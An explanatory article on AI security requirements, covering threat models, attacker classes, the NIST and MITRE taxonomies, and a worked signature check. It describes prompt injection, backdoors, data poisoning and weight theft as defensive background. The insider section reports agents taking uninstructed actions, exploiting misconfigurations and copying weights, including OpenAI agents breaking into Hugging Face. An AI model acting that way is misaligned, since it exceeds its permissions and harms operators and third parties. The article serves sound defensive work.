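# Security requirements for AI systems: protecting models, data and deployments against misuse, tampering and theft

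## What does it mean to make security a requirement of an AI system?

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to steal, alter or disable them, or use them to cause harm. An AI system here means a model together with the software, data, instructions and permissions through which people use it. The model consists largely of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

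Making security a requirement means writing down what must remain true of the system even when someone is trying to make it false. "Nobody outside the release team can copy the weights" is a security requirement, but "The system is secure" is too vague to be one because no test could settle whether the system meets it. A control is a measure that serves a requirement. It may be technical, such as an encrypted disk, or organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve every export of a file. Assurance is the evidence that the requirement holds. A company can easily have a control but very little assurance, for example if it has installed a lock that nobody has ever tried to force.

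### The parts an attacker can reach

An asset is anything an attacker would want to steal, alter or disable. In their 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list AI assets that include models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments of the model.

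An AI system is exposed to attack from the moment its developers collect training data. Much of that data comes from the internet, where strangers can post material, and an attacker who controls even part of it can insert or change examples. Attackers can also tamper with the training code. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes attackers who modify the random number generator or a third-party library. Training produces a file of weights, which is exposed both in storage and on its way to the servers that will run it. Many developers start from a model that another organisation trained, and so inherit whatever that organisation, or an intruder there, put into it.

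Once the model is in service, the operator gives it standing instructions (the system prompt) and connects it to databases and tools. The service is also open to the public, and some attacks require only the ability to send it questions. Logs and assessments are easy to overlook, but logs hold what users typed, and an internal report on a model's failure modes would show an attacker which weaknesses to exploit.

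Many attacks on these assets are ordinary computer crime. NIST leaves break-ins at the hosting platform to older taxonomies and concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, but an owner has to defend against both. The list of parts is also still growing. A successor draft that NIST (2026) opened for comment in November focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps.

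### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker can damage: confidentiality, integrity and availability. US law also uses them in its definition of an incident, which appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) and covers any event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises any of these properties of information or an information system.

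Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn a piece of information. A medical model breaches it if a stranger can question the model until it reveals a patient's record from the training data. Specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" for such leaks, as well as for leaks of the model's weights or design.

Integrity means that the system and its data stay as their owner intends, and that the system does its intended job. Researchers have caused an image classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. NIST counts this as an integrity violation, even though nobody changed the classifier's files, because the attacker forced the system to perform against its objectives.

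Availability means that users have timely and reliable access to the system. An attacker can reduce it by flooding the service with requests, as with any website. AI systems are also vulnerable to energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more computation than normal inputs do.

### Security, safety and robustness

People often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating them by intent. They define safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

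One illustration is a message that may arrive corrupted. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, the sender attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message by a public formula, and the recipient repeats the computation and compares the results. This catches accidents, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical.

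The same difference affects how one tests an AI system. To test for accidents, a tester can sample ordinary use and estimate how often the system fails. But if one input in a billion causes a failure, an adversary will look for that input and use it every time.

A self-driving car can be safe on the road but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep its records secret but give biased diagnoses. Safety and security also affect each other. A hijacked car may crash, which turns a security failure into a safety failure. Lin and colleagues point out that accepting input too readily, a safety flaw, also makes a model easier for an attacker to manipulate.

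"Safety" is also used much more broadly to cover harm of any origin, including malicious use, which makes security one part of safety. This broader sense is suited to describing harm, but the narrower one is more useful for choosing controls.

Intent is a clean criterion on paper and an awkward one in operation, since the operator of a misbehaving system usually sees the symptom first and learns the cause later, if at all. Standards writers have partly given up on the division. A provision in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure in one sentence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise treats attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US federal bodies have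 used in place of "AI" since autumn 2026.)

Agents make the division even harder to draw. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A control incident originates in the AI system itself, but it is also a cybersecurity incident if someone's computers or data come under attack, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction from anyone. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. Both pieces of advice would be equally useful against a human intruder.

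Robustness is a narrower property. A system is robust if it keeps working properly on unusual inputs, such as a road sign obscured by fog or one with a sticker designed to fool the classifier. Lin and colleagues place robustness to natural changes under safety, while NIST uses the word for the ability to withstand attacks. In either sense, robustness covers only part of security, because it does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights. NIST also describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, so a developer who hardens a classifier against hostile images may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary ones.

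### Misuse, tampering and extraction

Misuse means using a working system for harmful purposes that its developer forbids. The person responsible may be a paying customer with a valid password. The weights stay secret, the files stay unaltered and the service stays up, so misuse fits badly under the three traditional properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST gives misuse a separate category for generative AI, which produces text or images. The US statutory definition also covers misuse, because it counts violations of "acceptable use policies" as incidents.

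Tampering is unauthorised change to a model, its data, its instructions or the pipeline that builds and runs it. Its effects may appear long afterwards. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the model can still pass every ordinary test.

Extraction means recovering a model's abilities, parameters or training data from its answers. It differs from plain theft, in which someone copies the weights file. NCSC and CISA recommend standard cyber security practice to protect against direct access, and controls on the interface through which users send queries to protect against indirect access. Encryption can keep data secret throughout training, but the released model's answers can still reveal some of it.

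One of these problems can lead to another. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can then misuse the model on private machines, where the developer's filters and monitoring do not apply.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

A programmer who wants a bank's software to refuse withdrawals above the balance writes a line of code that does so, and a reviewer can read that line. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules that someone wrote, and that behaviour is stored in its weights. Two language models, one sound and one with a backdoor, can run on the same code, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by reading it.

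Repair is harder for the same reason. A programmer can fix ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, changing them and rerunning the tests. A model has no such lines, so its developer can only train it further, retrain it from an earlier point or put a filter around it, and any new training may change behaviour unrelated to the fault. This explains why ETSI's European standard requires developers to supply security patches "where possible", with contingency plans for cases where they cannot, and recommends that they test a major update as if it were a new model.

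In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which showed that a finite set of axioms cannot capture all of mathematics without gaps or contradictions, and that adding axioms leaves other gaps. Similarly, Vassilev argues that when a developer adds a rule to block one prompt, some other prompt will still get through.

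The proof shows that such prompts exist but gives no method for finding them, and hardening can still make them hard to find. Vassilev therefore sets a different goal of constant searching, updating and preparation for recovery, until a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. A developer can at least try to meet a requirement about how much effort an attacker must spend or how quickly the operator recovers, but can't promise that no prompt will ever defeat the safeguards.

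A further difference is that language models have no way to keep instructions separate from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a field meant for data and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating data as commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains that a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. The model therefore receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's document as the same kind of input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C thinks it may never be fully fixed.

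### Secure by design

"Secure by design" means that developers treat security as a core requirement from the first decisions through the whole life of the system. The alternative is retrofitting, which means adding protection after release, when problems appear. In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned of the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* repeated the warning that November and described cyber security as a precondition of AI safety.

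NCSC and CISA concede that the approach takes significant resources, but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. They do not estimate the saving. The best support for their argument is the history of SQL injection. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, yet when attacks peaked around 2010, databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had defences. According to David C, better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. AI is probably in a worse position than this comparison suggests, since website owners did have a complete fix available.

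Some protections cannot be added late. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording at least the source and the date of collection. If someone reports a year after training that an attacker had poisoned a certain web page, a developer with these records can check whether the page was in the data. Without them, the developer may never find out, and the only sure remedy is to assemble new data and train again. Permissions can also be hard to restrict later, for commercial reasons. If a company has sold an assistant on its freedom to act across a customer's accounts, restricting that freedom takes away part of what the customer bought.

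### One requirement, from aim to test

For example, one aim might be that no altered model may run. The asset is the weights file, and the attacker to plan for is someone who can write to the storage that holds it or interfere with it on its way to a server. The requirement is then that the service loads a model file only if it is bit-for-bit identical to one that the release team approved.

The control is a signature check before loading. It begins with a cryptographic hash, a short number *H(m)* computed from the file *m*. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A hash by itself has the weakness of the checksum, however. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will replace both. So the release team signs the hash with a private key that only it holds:

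*s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*)

The server holds the matching public key. When a file *m′* arrives with signature *s*, the server computes *H(m′)* and loads the file only if

Verify(public key, *H(m′)*, *s*) = true.

The public key can only check signatures, so an attacker who reads it cannot use it to forge one. NCSC and CISA advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures as soon as the model is trained. The timing matters because a signature cannot reveal changes made before it was created.

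For the test, an engineer copies an approved file, changes one byte and tries to load it. The server should refuse the file, record the attempt, and either keep running a known good version or return to one. The engineer should also try to load a file with no signature and one signed with the wrong key. The original file has to load too, because otherwise a server that refused every file would pass the test.

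A passed test provides assurance for this requirement only if the attacker can reach neither the private key nor the program that performs the check, since someone who can rewrite that program can remove the check. The signature proves only that the file is the one the release team approved. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before then, the team will have signed the compromised model, and the server will load it.

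## Why do ethics and safety guidelines ask for security, and how?

A signature check implements a decision that altered models must not run. Much of the public reasoning behind such decisions comes from AI ethics and safety guidelines, which governments, companies and researchers have issued in large numbers since about 2016. Most are voluntary, and they usually give little technical detail, but they explain whom security should protect and what else depends on it.

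### Security in the main guidelines

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) argued early on, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that an algorithm that takes over people's work inherits the social requirements of that work. For example, a machine vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs must withstand people who deliberately search for flaws, such as a shape that prevents the system from recognising a pistol placed next to it. They call this property robustness against manipulation. They wrote that it was "nearly the criterion" in information security, but that machine learning journals rarely mentioned it. Machine learning research now does address it, as NIST's taxonomy of attacks shows.

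In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published 23 principles drawn up around a conference at Asilomar in California. The sixth is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where feasible, which calls for assurance as well as security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate set of principles from another conference at the same site.

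The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. Security comes under "technical robustness and safety". According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page, this means systems need to be resilient and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. An assessment list helps developers check each requirement.

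The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed a month later and was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. One of its five principles, "Robustness, security and safety", is that systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions.

The OECD revised its AI principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Digital Policy Alert compared the two versions and counted three new provisions, plus others that the OECD had amended or moved. The OECD added a call for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse, placing it under human rights and democratic values, although the principle on security already mentioned foreseeable misuse. It also asked for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The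 OECD's 2026 copy lists no later revision.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The recommendation distinguishes safety risks (unwanted harms) from security risks (vulnerabilities to attack). Under it, developers and operators should prevent and eliminate both throughout a system's life.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, is much more concrete. It calls for physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, and run a programme to detect insider threats, in line with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. After release, they should monitor for misuse and consider paying outsiders who report weaknesses.

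In the same week, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They named intentional misuse as a source of substantial risk and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their list of issues to address includes safety, privacy and human oversight, but not the security of AI systems themselves. They were more concerned about people misusing powerful models than about people stealing or altering them.

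The declaration from the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has a separate section on security (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and supports voluntary measures led by industry, but sets no specific duties for the countries that endorsed the declaration. The ministry lists 90 countries among the endorsers, including the United States and China.

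### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents on AI ethics and found eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. They counted security under non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, which appeared in 60 documents (71%). This principle also covers safety, precaution, prevention, bodily and mental integrity, and "non-subversion". Privacy was a separate principle, appearing in 47 documents.

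The figure of 60 therefore doesn't show how many guidelines ask for security, because a document that promised only to avoid harm would qualify without mentioning attackers. The published table gives no separate figure for security.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, analysed a smaller set of 36 documents and found a theme of "safety and security" in 81% of them. It defines a safe system as one that performs as intended, and a secure system as one that resists compromise by unauthorised parties. The 81% figure is closer to a measure of security, but it still combines two properties that a developer would test differently.

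Another survey in the institute's summary gave security its own category and compared documents by type of author. Privacy and security were among the top themes in government documents, while corporations mentioned both much less than other institutions did. This gap matters because companies hold most of the valuable model weights. But it doesn't show that companies protect those weights badly, since a company may leave security to its engineers and not mention it in an ethics statement.

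The grouping also affects who reads the requirement. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) lists "security and safety" under "do no harm" and "technical robustness and safety" under "function well". If a team divided its work by these headings, it could assign the luggage scanner's resistance to attack to two groups or to none.

### Harm to other people

The guidelines most often ask for security because an insecure system can hurt people who never chose to use it. The G7's list of risks to test for includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and interference with critical infrastructure. If someone stole a model with such abilities, the harm to strangers could far exceed the developer's financial loss.

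This creates an incentive problem. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A control that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer (1% of $1 billion) but $110 million to society as a whole (1% of $11 billion). If the control costs $50 million, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it, even though society would gain.

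The G7's comparison with trade secrets may set too low a standard for models whose theft would mostly harm others, because companies decide how well to protect a trade secret by what its loss would cost them.

### The privacy of people in the data

Training data can contain medical records, private messages and photographs, often those of people who have no dealings with the developer. These people cannot choose a more careful company or change a password, so they depend on whoever holds the data to protect it.

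UNESCO describes privacy as essential to human dignity, autonomy and agency, and wants it protected throughout a system's life. The G7 suggests training techniques that preserve privacy, and testing that a model does not reveal confidential data. Part of this duty is already law in Europe, where Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation obliges organisations that process personal data to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to secure it. PANELFIT's data protection guide, *Resilience to attack and security*, connects the expert group's requirement to this article.

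But security is only part of privacy. A company could encrypt medical records perfectly and still have had no right to collect them. UNESCO's principle therefore also covers how organisations collect, use, share and delete data.

### Promises that depend on security

Finally, guidelines ask for security because an attack can break promises made under the other principles about how a system behaves. The EU expert group warned in its full guidelines that an attack can change a system's data and behaviour, so that it makes different decisions or shuts down.

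An auditor might test a bank's lending model and find that it treats applicants fairly. If an intruder then alters the model so that it rejects most applicants from one district, the audit was accurate but no longer describes the model the bank is running. A promise of transparency can also fail if the intruder changes the records that explain each decision.

Human oversight is just as open to attack. The OECD wants people to be able to override a system that behaves badly. An attacker who can disable the override takes that control away from the operator, and one who can trigger it can shut down a service that a hospital relies on. The override therefore needs its own security requirement, such as allowing only two named roles to use it and no other account to change it.

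Bostrom and Yudkowsky include "incorruptibility" in their criteria for algorithms that replace human judgment, alongside responsibility, transparency and predictability. This may be the strongest reason to ask for security, because it applies even to systems that hold no secrets and could not help build a weapon. But security cannot supply the other values. Protecting the lending model from tampering would not correct any unfairness it had when the bank approved it.

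### Are the principles too vague to build from?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compares AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on a few broad principles. Medicine has supports that he finds missing in AI development: common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Without these, he argues, agreement on principles may hide deep disagreement about what they require.

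Some guidelines on security are vague. UNESCO wants vulnerabilities to attack "eliminated" but gives no test for whether they have been, and Vassilev's proof shows that guardrails cannot eliminate vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer still. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. Jobin and colleagues found that authors who endorsed the same principle differed substantially on what it meant and how to implement it.

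The usual reply is that principles were only a starting point. The G7 presented its code as guidance for the period while governments develop more detailed rules, and standards bodies such as ETSI have since written specific provisions. Security was also easier to put into practice than fairness from the beginning, because engineers already had decades of experience protecting computers, whereas there is no comparable routine for deciding what counts as a fair loan. Engineers can turn "limited access" to weights into a list of permitted accounts, a log of every access and a test in which an account outside the list tries to copy the file.

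This answers the complaint about method but does not address two of Mittelstadt's points, the level of protection and accountability. The G7 wants measures "commensurate to the risks", but two developers can accept those words and disagree about whether to prepare for a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service. A standard can specify how to sign a file without settling that question. On accountability, OECD recommendations carry a political commitment but are not legally binding, and a company that ignores a voluntary code may face no penalty.

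### Where security conflicts with other values

UNESCO acknowledges that its principles can conflict. It requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Whoever proposes a restriction must therefore justify it, though these conditions do not settle particular cases.

Transparency can conflict with security. UNESCO accepts that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security, but adds that serious threats to human rights may require sharing code or datasets. The severity of the conflict depends on what information is disclosed. A bank can usually tell an applicant why it refused a loan without helping an attacker much. But the G7 asks developers to publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and such a report could reveal a weakness that attackers can still exploit. A developer can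 reduce that risk by fixing the weakness first or by giving the details only to a regulator.

Weights are a harder case. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so outside researchers can study it and small companies can adapt it without permission, but the developer can't recall copies already in circulation. The G7's code covers "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, so it doesn't rule out open-weight releases. It leaves open whether a developer should approve the release of a particular model.

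Openness can also improve security, because outsiders can find mistakes in a public method, such as one for checking signatures. A developer who wants to keep something secret should therefore be able to name the attack that publication would make easier.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy. To find misuse, a developer may need to examine what users type, which can include details of their illnesses, legal troubles or employers' plans. Deleting logs after a week limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder to notice misuse spread over several months. Automated filters can reduce how many conversations staff read, but they still process everyone's messages. The G7 asks for monitoring and for disclosure of privacy policies that cover users' prompts. Disclosure informs users of the monitoring but does not show that the amount of monitoring is justified.

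Equal access conflicts with vetting, in which developers check who people are before letting them use certain abilities of a model. UNESCO wants inclusive access to AI and places a duty of solidarity on the most technologically advanced countries. The governments in New Delhi also called for wider and more affordable access. But a model that helps find software flaws is useful to both defenders and criminals, so developers may want to offer the model's full abilities only to people whose work they can confirm.

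Such checks are easiest for employees of well-known institutions to pass. An independent researcher, or one at a small university in a country where the developer has no contacts, may have equally good reasons to use the model but no document that the developer recognises. These users have also had little say in the guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found that the United States and Britain had issued more than a third of the documents in their survey, and that no African or South American country had issued one independently of an international organisation. Developers can reduce the burden on users by accepting several kinds of evidence, allowing appeals and vetting people only for the dangerous abilities. Vetting every user of the whole model would be hard to defend as proportionate if the developer can restrict a dangerous ability separately.

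## Who attacks AI systems, and what do they want?

The G7's code leaves each developer to decide which attackers to prepare for. A threat model records that decision by describing who might attack a system, what they want, what access they have and what they can do.

### Building a threat model

A team can build a threat model in six steps:

1. List the assets, from training data and weights to logs.
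2. Name the adversaries and what each of them wants.
3. State each adversary's access, skill, money and time.
4. Place each attack at a point in the system's life, such as data collection, training or daily use.
5. Rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
6. Record what the threat model leaves out, and why.

Developers often neglect the third step. When they assess whether a new model could help with serious misuse, they routinely leave the assumed attacker vague or unstated, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). A finding that a model gives little help with a cyberattack may hold for a beginner but not for an experienced team with its own servers. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

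A team that ranks attacks should give its reasons as well as its ratings. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), a study of cyberattacks on US emergency services, rates a flood of calls to 911 as medium in likelihood, because such attacks have happened but require many compromised devices, and medium in impact, because crews could still respond to emergencies. It rates forged radio messages as much less likely but more severe.

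Likelihood also depends on how many people try. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An attack that anyone can try from home may therefore deserve a higher rank than it would get from its success rate alone.

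The last step stops people from relying on a threat model for attacks it does not cover. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out data poisoning, misuse through the normal interface and most prompt injection. RAND chose weights partly because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. They are also easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

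### Motives

An attacker's motive helps predict which asset is at risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes several types of attacker. Cyberterrorists want disruption or destruction. Hacktivists act for a political or social cause, and typically deface websites or leak incriminating data. Thrill seekers act out of curiosity or for entertainment, and may cause damage by accident. Criminals usually want money, so they are more likely to target customer records than a model's design.

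Rival developers and states may want the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, because of better algorithms, the computing a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone who stole two years of improvements could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing.

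Many people who misuse AI have no interest in damaging or stealing it. A fraudster, for example, needs the model to work well so that it writes convincing letters.

### NIST's classification of attacks

Security teams can use NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), to understand how an attack will work, which they can't infer from an attacker's motive. It first separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI. It then classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

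The stage is either training or deployment. The goal is to damage availability, integrity or privacy or, with generative AI, to enable misuse. For generative AI there are four capabilities:

- control over some of the training data
- control over the model itself, for example through a service that lets customers train it further
- control over resources the model will read, such as web pages or documents
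- query access, meaning the ability to send the model questions.

Knowing which capabilities an attacker needs is especially useful to a defender, because removing one can rule out an attack. In the usual backdoor attack on a predictive model, the attacker needs to influence both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. A developer can prevent this attack by keeping attackers away from either one, although someone who can change the training code can plant a backdoor that way instead.

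Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what its answers reveal. Gray-box attackers are in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but researchers study white-box attacks to test how a system would perform in the worst case.

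Relying on attackers to stay ignorant would be unwise. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction can give an attacker the knowledge needed for stronger attacks. Some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones.

The taxonomy does not classify attackers by identity, motive or budget. It also gives no advice on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. An organisation has to add its likely attackers and its acceptable level of risk to its own threat model.

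The 2025 edition has only about half a page on agent security. It explains that familiar attacks become more dangerous when a model has tools, because a hijacked agent could run an attacker's code or send out private data. The index gives each type of attack an identifier but has no entry for agent hijacking. An analyst would have to file it under a broader entry such as indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from a third party.

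NIST added a separate index for attacks on agents in the successor draft of 9 November 2026, so that security teams can refer to these attacks precisely. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so its categories may still change.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' methods. It extends MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue to AI systems. Its main form is a matrix. Each column is a tactic (a goal of the attacker, such as gaining initial access), and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. An analyst can use ATLAS to trace an attack step by step and decide where to look for evidence of it.

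OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes lists of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models and, separately, for agents. The lists are mainly for developers who need to know what to check first. They are much shorter than ATLAS and describe types of weakness or risk rather than the attacker's actions. OWASP is also developing a scoring system for agent risks, which it calls a "living framework" because it expects to update the list of risks.

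OWASP's lists and ATLAS are complementary, and organisations that advised NIST on agent security cited both, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A hospital's developers could use an OWASP list while designing an assistant, and its security team could use ATLAS to plan monitoring.

Each of these frameworks has gaps. Zhang notes that frameworks such as ATLAS rely on observed behaviour, so they are less useful for anticipating attackers nobody has seen yet. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises both ATLAS and OWASP's language model list for limited coverage of agents and of the full life cycle of a system, though Cisco was proposing its own framework, and OWASP now has a separate list for agents.

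Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company merged prompt injection and jailbreaks in its taxonomy because researchers would classify the hardest cases differently. Merging them may simplify labelling, but a threat model should separate them where possible because the attackers differ. The person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, whereas the attacker in indirect prompt injection is a third party and the user is often the victim.

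### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), and it uses these classes to define its security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional attack | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
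| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | About ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | About 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency could fall in OC4 for routine work and in OC5 for its most important target. Other researchers have used the classes for attacks unrelated to weights. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns OC1 to an amateur who commits email fraud and OC3 to a crime syndicate that targets banks.

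To estimate what each class of attacker could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to an armed break-in. Experts helped score each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only common security measures.

Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that leaves states out of its threat model can therefore omit controls that address only those eight.

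The scores are rough summaries of opinion. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead, because an agency that has already developed a tool can reuse it cheaply, even if another attacker would need $500,000 to build or buy one.

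RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification, since each class is assumed to have all the abilities of those below it. Cyberterrorists, for example, may have plenty of money but have historically had little technical skill. Zhang proposes six separate attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These describe attackers more accurately, but a single scale makes it easier to set a common standard.

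### Insiders

Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors. They are hard to rank by resources because their access can replace skill and money. RAND's definition of OC2, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), specifies "no preexisting access to the organization". A clerk with no budget may be able to open files that an OC2 attacker could not reach.

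Insiders may act alone, or an outsider may bribe, threaten or recruit them. RAND's list of methods includes placing a candidate in a job at the target company. Insiders can also do harm unintentionally. In their study of AI know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of employees who reveal secrets in casual conversations or conference talks. Their experts considered threats involving people highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5.

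Some threat models now include the AI system itself as a possible insider. An agent working inside a company may have an account, access to internal files and little supervision. If it takes a harmful action that nobody requested, defences against outside intruders may not help, because it already has access.

NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent that leaks files without such direction is the source of the leak, but if it was following instructions someone planted in a document, the outside attacker is the primary cause. An agent could also cause harm without hacking, for example by making unauthorised payments or contacting outsiders. The agencies advise developers to look especially closely at ways an agent could copy model weights, a risk that security teams have usually associated with human thieves. They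 published this advice three months after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Cisco has similarly added "Agentic Autonomy Failures" to its taxonomy. An organization can treat an agent as a possible insider without deciding whether it has motives, since human insiders also cause damage through honest mistakes. But some safeguards against human insiders, such as reference checks and the threat of prosecution, do not work on agents, so the organization has to rely more on permissions and monitoring.

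### Example: a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that reads patients' letters, looks up their records and drafts replies. The model runs on the hospital's own server, and a clerk approves every draft. The hospital might begin with these four assets:

| Asset | Attacker | Access | Harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Criminal who hides instructions in a letter | Can send letters | A reply reveals another patient's details | While handling a letter, the assistant can open only the record of the patient named in it |
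| Replies | Impostor who writes in a patient's name | Can send letters | The impostor receives private information | Replies go only to the address already on file, after a clerk approves them |
| Model file | Intruder with a stolen administrator password | Can change files in storage | Altered advice reaches many patients | The server loads only a model file that the hospital has approved |
| Logs of letters and drafts | Curious or bribed employee | Has a valid staff account | Someone learns of a neighbour's illness | Staff can open only the logs of cases assigned to them |

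In NIST's terms, the criminal in the first row attacks during deployment, aims to compromise privacy and controls a resource the model reads. The attack requires no knowledge of the model and could fall into OC1. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which planted instructions make a model in an email program forward private messages to the attacker.

The hospital might rank the risk from letters first because anyone can send one and keep trying. An altered model file is less likely, since the intruder needs an administrator's password, but it could affect every reply until someone noticed. The hospital might leave out OC5 operations because it could not afford to defend against them. It should record that decision and reconsider it if a head of state becomes a patient.

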